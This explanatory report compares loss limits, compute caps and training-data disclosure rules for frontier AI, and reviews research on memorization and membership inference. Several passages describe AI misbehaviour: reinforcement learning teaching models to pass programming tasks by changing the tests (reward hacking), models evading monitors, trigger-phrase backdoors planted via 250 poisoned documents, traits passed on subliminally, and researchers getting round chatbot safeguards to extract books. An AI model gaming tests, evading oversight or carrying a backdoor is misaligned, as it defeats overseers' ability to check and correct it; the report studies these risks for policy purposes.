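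A given fall in loss is harder to interpret because the lowest possible loss is unknown. If that were 0.50 on OpenAI's code, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove 14% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove 39%. Developers therefore can't tell from the loss alone how large an improvement they would allow by moving the limit. Loss also has no clear link to practical tests, so a limit of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any known danger.

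Larsen and colleagues think these uncertainties affect only when to apply a limit, and that AI progress should slow down now in any case. They cite weak control over models, poor security at AI companies and a society unprepared for AI systems that improve themselves. This is a reasonable answer for people who share that view, but someone who wants to slow development only when there is a specific danger would still need other tests to decide where to set the limit.

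### Unused methods

A limit on loss would stop companies from training better base models, but they could still discover methods for doing so. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused methods an overhang. If developers later lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, they could apply all these methods at once. Other groups could also use leaked or stolen methods without observing any limit. Stein-Perlman expects China to steal the methods eventually and the slowdown to end suddenly.

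Suppose developers hold their models at a loss of 0.70 for a year while available compute grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient. They could then train with 12 times as much effective compute. With an exponent of 0.05, the loss would fall to about 0.62 in the next training run. That is the same loss they would have reached without the limit, but they would not have seen or tested any of the models in between.

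The year's delay may still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Developers could avoid much of the jump by lowering the limit in small steps. Lowering it from 0.70 to 0.68, for example, would allow about 1.8 times as much effective compute under the same assumptions. Pachocki's successive limits could work this way, though he does not say how far apart they should be.

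Other ways to slow AI development have the same problem. A company that has moved its chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and a company that has delayed using a new model still has it. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss creates a somewhat smaller overhang than a limit on all abilities, since companies could keep using their advances in post-training. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

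### The risk of more reinforcement learning

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies could train smaller base models and improve them through much longer post-training.

Reinforcement learning also rewards successful cheating. If a model can pass a programming exercise by changing the tests instead of fixing the program, training may teach it to do so. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

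The incidents show that badly designed environments can do harm, but not that a given gain in ability is always riskier when it comes from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also presents measurements of models' alignment getting worse, but calls them only "suggestive evidence". Mowshowitz thinks Kaplan takes these measurements too literally, but agrees with the conclusion and would expect more reinforcement learning to make alignment worse even if the scores improved.

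### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan does not want to abandon loss as a measure. He proposes that companies also track three other things:

- the abilities of a model after post-training, measured by an index such as the ECI
- whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

An index of the finished model's abilities would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The evasion test is closer to Pachocki's condition for crossing a limit, since it measures whether developers can still monitor their models. Measuring how much research speeds up would help with the overhang, because a company could improve its methods rapidly without training a model that uses them.

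A developer can forecast a model's loss before a large training run, but can measure the model's abilities and its skill at evading monitors only after training. By then the company already has the model, and someone could steal it. A limit on abilities would therefore need either a way to forecast them or a rule for finished models that exceed the limit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule for that period requiring companies to wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

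A limit on loss would require outside checks, because otherwise only the developer could measure an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

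### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project supports Pachocki's proposal even in its simple form, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. But it prefers a limit on the share of compute that a company uses for research into more capable models. The group designed that alternative, so its comparison of the two is not independent.

Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by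 about a year. Such a limit would slow both pretraining and post-training, including the experiments that produce new methods.

Stein-Perlman also prefers this approach, because he thinks limits should apply to AI research as a whole. His second choice is a deployment lag, which elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define as a rule that a company may do AI research only with models of at least a certain age, or with models no more capable than those. They judge limits on research compute to be as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The compute limit would slow research immediately, and the lag would have more effect in the long run. California's SB 27 contains a version of each.

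Enforcing either rule would require knowing how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. A limit on loss has the same weakness, because an auditor can't measure the loss of a model they don't know exists.

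### What each kind of limit catches

Kaplan objects to using loss alone but calls it "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". The main reason is that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, according to a comment Mowshowitz quotes from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute, but a well-chosen limit on loss could include them.

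The table compares the compute threshold with the limit on loss in five cases. It assumes that the threshold counts post-training compute, as California's does, and that the limit on loss applies only to base models.

| Case | Compute threshold | Limit on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining with the same compute | Misses the improvement | Catches it |
| A large but inefficient training run | Catches it | May allow it |
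| Long reinforcement learning on an existing base model | Catches it if the total is high enough | Misses it |
| A small model trained on a stronger model's answers | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| More attempts at each task when the model runs | Misses it | Misses it |

Compute is also harder to disguise than loss. A developer can raise a model's measured loss by altering its output, but can lower its reported compute only by doing less computation or hiding some of it. An auditor can check the reported figure against records of chips and electricity use. A compute threshold can also cover models trained on DNA or protein sequences, for which loss on computer code is not a meaningful measure.

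A rule that used both measures would catch the first three cases in the table. Catching the last two requires testing the finished model with different amounts of compute at run time.

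## Recording what went into the training data

Compute and loss figures don't show which texts a model learned from. Those texts determine whose writing and personal details the model might reproduce, and very few of them can be enough to give it a hidden flaw. Nobody can check them all by reading. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words, which would take one person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. Everyone, including the developer, therefore depends on records of where the text came from. Much of that information is lost between collecting the web pages and training the model.

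### From web page to training passage

Most training text starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. Many developers use snapshots of billions of pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organization that releases them regularly. Common Crawl stores each page with its address and download date, so the record of where the text came from is still good at this point. But the address identifies only the site that served the page, and that site may not be the text's original publisher or rights holder.

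The developer's software then extracts the main text and discards menus, adverts and footers, which often contain the author's name or the copyright notice. Filters remove spam, text in unwanted languages and pages that a program scores as low quality. They can delete most of a crawl, and a list of the remaining sources does not show what they removed or why. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure laws leave these practices and the reasons for them hidden.

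Removing duplicates loses more information. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article and 40 other sites copy it. If the software keeps one of the 41 copies at random, it has a 2.4% chance of keeping the newspaper's own. The newspaper could search the final dataset for its web address and find nothing, even though the model trained on its article.

Next, the developer decides how much of each source to use, repeating some and cutting others. The software turns the documents into tokens, joins them end to end, splits them into passages of equal length and shuffles the passages. One passage might contain the end of a recipe, a whole forum post and the start of a court ruling, with no addresses attached.

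Many developers also have a language model rewrite some of the text. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 so that it could train the model on the same facts in different words instead of repeating identical passages. The facts in a rewritten article come from the original author, while the wording and any new mistakes come from the model that rewrote it. The rewritten text doesn't show either source unless the developer records both.

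Keeping better records would take little storage. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes. If they come from 10 billion documents, storing 200 bytes about the origin and processing of each would add 2 terabytes, or about 3%. Collecting the information is harder, because the record has to start with the crawl, and many developers build on datasets that other people have already cleaned and merged.

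### Audits of datasets and developers

Even small, carefully assembled datasets were poorly documented. In an early large audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the sources and licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections. They found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed and the error rate for licences was above 50%. These datasets should have been among the easiest to document, because they had identifiable creators and were far smaller than a web crawl. A developer who relied on the hosting sites could have broken a licence without knowing it.

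Information about whole models is also scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 types of information that a developer could disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because the test was harder, as 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

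Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Of the 100 items, 34 concern what goes into a model, and 20 of those are about data. The median company earned 6 of the 34 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34, so a commercial developer can disclose this information. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses and may gain more from disclosure than a company with a popular chatbot.

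### What the EU and California require

Both the EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's rule applies to all general-purpose models, including those below its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Providers have to fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's law, AB 2013, lists 12 topics, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

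| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | General-purpose models on the EU market | Generative AI systems offered to Californians since January 2022 |
| Amount of data | One of three size bands | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |
| Sources | Large public datasets, and the top 10% of websites by amount of text scraped | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider used any, and the type of media | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
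| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself, but the state can probably use its unfair competition law |

The EU's form is more specific, but it still allows very broad answers. For text, the size bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle band can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The provider does not have to disclose how much of the training data came from each source.

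A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type that the provider used. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave unnamed a dataset of 300 billion tokens, as much as GPT-3 was trained on. The list of websites covers only the top 10% of those that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it, which would rarely include a personal blog. Small companies can give a shorter list. A provider that uses Common Crawl instead of scraping has to name the dataset but not the sites in it.

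The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. Its AI Office, which enforces the rule, will not check whether a model was trained on any particular work. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compares the form with the organization's own earlier proposal and objects that broad ranges have replaced precise figures for the size, composition and origin of datasets.

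### Compliance and objections

The EU duty took effect in August 2025, but providers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. They graded each on 242 points covering completeness and usability. According to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed, and open-source developers received the good grades.

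Many more summaries appeared as 2 August 2026 approached, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that as of that week no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most had used Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders could not look up the pages in that snapshot. Some of the wording was too vague to be useful, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

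By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one. These include GPT-5.6 Sol and IBM's Granite 4.2, even though IBM scored high on the transparency index. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some providers may argue that a summary for a related model is enough. Models released in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

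The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity.

xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

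In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, so developers still have to publish information about their training data. The judge faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and a higher court heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November.

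The statements companies have posted so far make the trade-secret argument look weak. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's statement groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and that xAI's is similar. A competitor could learn little from such categories. But the law calls for a "high-level" summary without specifying how detailed it must be, and xAI would have a stronger case if the state demanded more detail. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

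Supporters of the law expect more from such summaries. The Knight Institute's page for *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. California says disclosure also lets buyers compare systems and see where the systems' biases may come from. The current summaries give only limited help with this, because nearly every large model was trained on much the same broad categories of data.

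### Planted documents

Even a complete and accurate list of sources could miss a serious problem. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because they don't include the phrase.

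The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

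The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already makes text noticeably worse. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text. At 0.1%, the share used in one such study, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of this length to affect the 13-billion-parameter model. If the required number is constant instead, larger datasets give developers no extra protection. They may also make an attack easier, because they offer more places to plant a document.

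Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples and much less on their share of the data.

The experiments have important limits. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total, so the figure of 250 may not hold for the leading models. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than secretly sabotaging a program. The German backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them through the developer's filters.

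A random check would be very unlikely to find so few documents. Suppose a dataset has ten billion documents and an inspector examines one million of them. Each document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked, so the expected number of planted documents in the sample is

250 × 1,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.025

The chance of finding even one planted document is about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to examine about 1.2% of the dataset, or 119 million documents. At three minutes each, that would take one person about 680 years of nonstop work. The inspector would also have to recognize a planted document on sight.

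Sampling works much better for common problems. If one document in a thousand contains a private phone number, the same sample of a million documents would include about 1,000 that do. For rare problems, software can scan the whole dataset, but someone has to know what to look for.

A record of each document's origin would be most useful once someone suspects an attack. If a user discovers a trigger phrase, the developer could search the training data for it, find the sites that the matching documents came from and check what else came from those sites. The published summary would probably not be detailed enough for this, since it would list only "Common Crawl".

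### Text written by other models

Reading every document would still not be enough if the text came from another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes took on the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although its training data never mentioned cats.

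The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a small open model from Alibaba. It largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain a pattern that only a closely related model learns. A love of cats is harmless, but a developer who trains a new model on its predecessor's output might pass on a serious flaw in the same way.

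Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, pretraining on AI-written text may carry much less of this risk. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test the explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable.

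The experiment means that a record has to identify the model that wrote the text and the instructions the model received, as well as describe the text. An inspector who saw only the numbers would have no reason to reject them. The EU's form covers the model's name but not its instructions. It also leaves out the use of AI to clean or enrich data, so a developer who had a model add descriptions to millions of images would not have to report the descriptions as synthetic data.

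The chain of models can also be long. One model may learn from the answers of a second, which trained on text that a third had rewritten. If any developer in the chain kept no record, later developers can't recover the missing information. They also collect unlabelled AI-written text from the web without meaning to.

### Partial records and open datasets

Summaries can still be useful without listing every document. If a provider names its crawler, website owners can block it from future visits. Authors can use the collection dates to check whether the provider could have copied a particular work. Naming the Common Crawl version would take one line and could point outsiders to billions of pages. The European Commission calls its form a "common minimal baseline", and providers can disclose more.

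A few developers publish or document nearly everything. The AI Accountability Lab gave its best grades to groups such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the open model Apertus. When the text itself is public, a writer can search it for a sentence, and a researcher can look for planted documents without the developer's permission. Researchers can also use open datasets to test methods that infer training data from a finished model, because they already know what the data contains.

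If a company trains on copyrighted books or private messages, publishing its training data would spread them further and might break the law, even where training on them was legal. If it also disclosed its filters, competitors could copy years of work and attackers could look for gaps. A developer can instead publish only the web addresses and the processing code, but pages change or disappear, so nobody could rebuild exactly the same dataset a few years later.

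A developer that cannot publish its data could keep a full record of every document and let an independent examiner search it. The examiner could then answer a copyright holder's question about a single book without making the rest of the dataset public. Wan and colleagues include outside access to the data as one of their 100 items.

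## Working back from a finished model to its training data

When a developer keeps its training records private, outsiders can still look for traces of the training text in the finished model. The model may reproduce a passage word for word, or predict it better than a model that never trained on it. Researchers who have the parameters and the training text can also estimate which documents made a particular output more likely. All of these methods depend on scale, because a model with more parameters can store more text, but has less room for each token as the training set grows.

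### Extracting passages word for word

A model has memorized a passage if someone can recover the passage from it. To test for this, researchers usually split a training passage in two, give the model the first part and check whether its most likely continuation matches the second part exactly. If the training text included "My phone number is 555-6789", the prompt would be "My phone number is".

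Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on The Pile. A model succeeded only if it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Passages that occurred more often in the training text were easier to extract. Longer prompts also raised the success rate, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 for the largest model.

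To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had not trained on The Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Carlini and colleagues estimated from a second, random sample that the largest GPT-Neo model could reproduce at least 1% of The Pile that GPT-2 could not.

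The way developers prepare the training text can affect memorization more than model size does. A 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family memorized a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Meta had removed duplicates, but it had also changed the mix of sources, so either could be the reason. A more controlled comparison used two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on the same web text with and without its duplicates. Among passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, the model trained with duplicates reproduced 3.6% and the other reproduced 1.2%. Removing duplicates did not help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because the software missed some near-identical copies.

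### The capacity of a model

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the maximum amount of information a model can store. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying one takes 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, only 1 more bit is needed to specify it, so the model must have stored the other 10.

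As the researchers added data, the total information stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for random labels.

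At 3.6 bits per parameter, the average capacity for each training token is 3.6N/D.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Capacity per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.18 |
| A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 0.17 |

These are large extrapolations, since the models in the capacity experiments had at most 20 million parameters. The DeepSeek figure also assumes that a mixture-of-experts model can use all its parameters for storage, which Morris and colleagues did not test.

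A model with Chinchilla's loss needs about 2.8 bits to specify each token of ordinary text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, can store only 0.6% of the bits needed to specify its training text, so most of that text can leave little trace. But a model does not divide its capacity equally across the text. A novel of 100,000 tokens would take up about 280,000 bits, roughly a millionth of the model's capacity, so the model could store thousands of novels and still have nearly all its capacity left.

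Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. With enough text, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Their remaining successes therefore came from good prediction rather than memory.

### Whole books in open and commercial models

Averages like these are of little use for judging a particular work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection used to train several of them. The study moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Even if each of those tokens had a probability of 90%, the probability of producing all 50 would be only 0.5%. The study counted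 a passage as memorized if the probability for all 50 was at least 0.1%.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table shows how much of two novels was made up of passages that a model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts.

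| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 1 65B trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, so it had roughly ten times as much capacity per token as Llama 3.1 70B, yet it memorized much less of Harry Potter. Average capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one book a model has memorized. This is probably partly because popular books are quoted and copied all over the web, but models of similar size from different companies also differ. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 4% and 6%.

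Two checks support the method. Llama models produced almost nothing from books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied passages such as verses from the King James Bible. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" to continue, and it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book.

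Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, and users cannot see their token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues nevertheless recovered long passages from four of them in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each chatbot the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book and Grok 3 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 4.0%, but only after the researchers got round their safeguards.

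These are the best results from different settings, so they cannot be used to rank the four companies. Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorized. The study shows that commercial models can contain whole books, but does not estimate how many.

### Comparing a model with one that never saw the text

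A model may have trained on a text even if no one can extract it. Membership inference looks for a weaker trace, an unusually low loss on the text. It is hard to decide what counts as unusual, because any good model has a low loss on a recipe full of stock phrases, even if it never trained on that recipe.

The strongest methods therefore train comparison models, some with the text and some without it. Suppose the loss on an essay is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.15 for models trained without the essay, a mean of 2.10 for models trained with it, and a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A loss of 2.10 is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a model trained on the essay as for one that wasn't. If the standard deviation were 0.02, it would be about 23 times as likely. This ratio is the basis of LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced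 in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

Researchers usually summarize accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Early tests on language models reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many compared old training texts with newer outside texts, so a method could succeed by recognizing a text's date or topic.

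Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed most of this problem by drawing both groups from The Pile. Five methods, tested on models with up to 12 billion parameters, scored below 0.6 on nearly every kind of text. Scores were low partly because the models were trained on so much text, most of it only about once, and partly because documents outside the training set often share text with it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also occurred somewhere in it, as did 76.9% of those in computer code.

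These methods used at most one existing model for comparison, and they might have worked with better comparisons. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 comparison models for each test. With 20 training tokens per parameter and one pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7.

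Of the 1,000 texts that the membership test LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. None of the other 713 could realistically be extracted from the model, as even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A membership test can therefore detect training on texts that the model would almost never reproduce.

### The effect of scale on membership tests

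Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to test when the amount of text was fixed, but they found no steady trend when the text increased in proportion to the parameters. In the second case, the AUC was 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.55 for one with a billion. Repetition had a clearer effect. The AUC was 0.74 for a model trained with two passes over half the text and 0.62 for one trained with a single pass over all of it.

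Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the success of a simple loss test from the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its dataset. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of training texts the test finds with the share of texts it flags that really are training texts. Guessing scores 0.5. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the curve predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 on three increasingly large datasets, and the actual scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. The curve also predicts that the test does no better than guessing on an average text when a model has more than about 100 training tokens per parameter, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier table has 214.

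Some training texts can still be detected in large models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detection methods on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They compared training texts with texts outside the training data, matched by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best methods had an average AUC of 0.68. One of the simplest, which divides a text's loss by its compressed file size, averaged 0.59 on pretraining text and 0.78 on text from a later training stage, mainly because of a curated set of mathematics problems. Scores improved between the 1-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models but levelled off at 32 billion.

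Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to a perfect comparison. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, keeping the same data in the same order but replacing 0.2% of the passages. For the replacements, they made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and included one from each pair at random. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had not been trained on any of these documents.

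Training once on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its partner. This effect is real but small compared with the variation between documents. With the twin for comparison, the AUC was 0.77. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents, the main test identified 3.8% of the training documents. A refined version with a separate threshold for each type of text identified 31%.

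| Study | Largest model | Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 12 billion | None, or one existing model | Below 0.6 for most text |
| Hayes and colleagues | 1 billion | 128 models trained for the purpose | 0.55–0.70 |
| Shi and colleagues | 32 billion | None for the best simple method | 0.68 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | Twin trained without the text | 0.77 |

A 1% false positive rate may be far too high for searching a large archive. Suppose the model trained on 1,000 of an archive's 100,000 documents. At the rates of the main test, a search would correctly flag 38 documents and wrongly flag 990, so fewer than 4% of the flagged documents would be ones the model trained on.

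Repetition again made detection much easier. Most documents became detectable at the 1% error rate after they had appeared in the training data between four and eight times. Post-training removed little of the evidence, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the full official process. Later pretraining removed more, and documents from the first 4,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

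### Why false accusations are hard to rule out

An author who wants to prove that a company trained a model on a book has to show that their test would rarely give a false positive. Measuring that error rate requires models that resemble the company's model but were never trained on the book. Only the company could make such models, and doing so would require another training run. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) therefore argues that most such proofs are unsound.

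A different book is not an adequate substitute. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the log probability of scientific papers that neither model had trained on rose by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that training on a specific paper added. The retrained model had trained on other papers of the same kind, which made it better at predicting all of them. Someone who compared only the two models' losses could easily have accused the developer of using papers it had not used.

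One sound exception is for an author to choose a random string from a million possibilities and publish it with the book. Because the choice is random, a model that has not trained on the string has only a one-in-a-million chance of giving it the lowest loss of the million. The author has to publish the string before the company collects the text, and it may need to appear many times to leave a measurable trace. Watermarked text works on a similar principle. Extraction is also convincing, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce hundreds of words of a particular novel by chance.

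### Testing a whole collection

A publisher or newspaper can combine the evidence from many texts. If the effect on each text is small but real, averaging over more texts reduces the random variation and leaves the effect. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only an earlier saved copy of the model.

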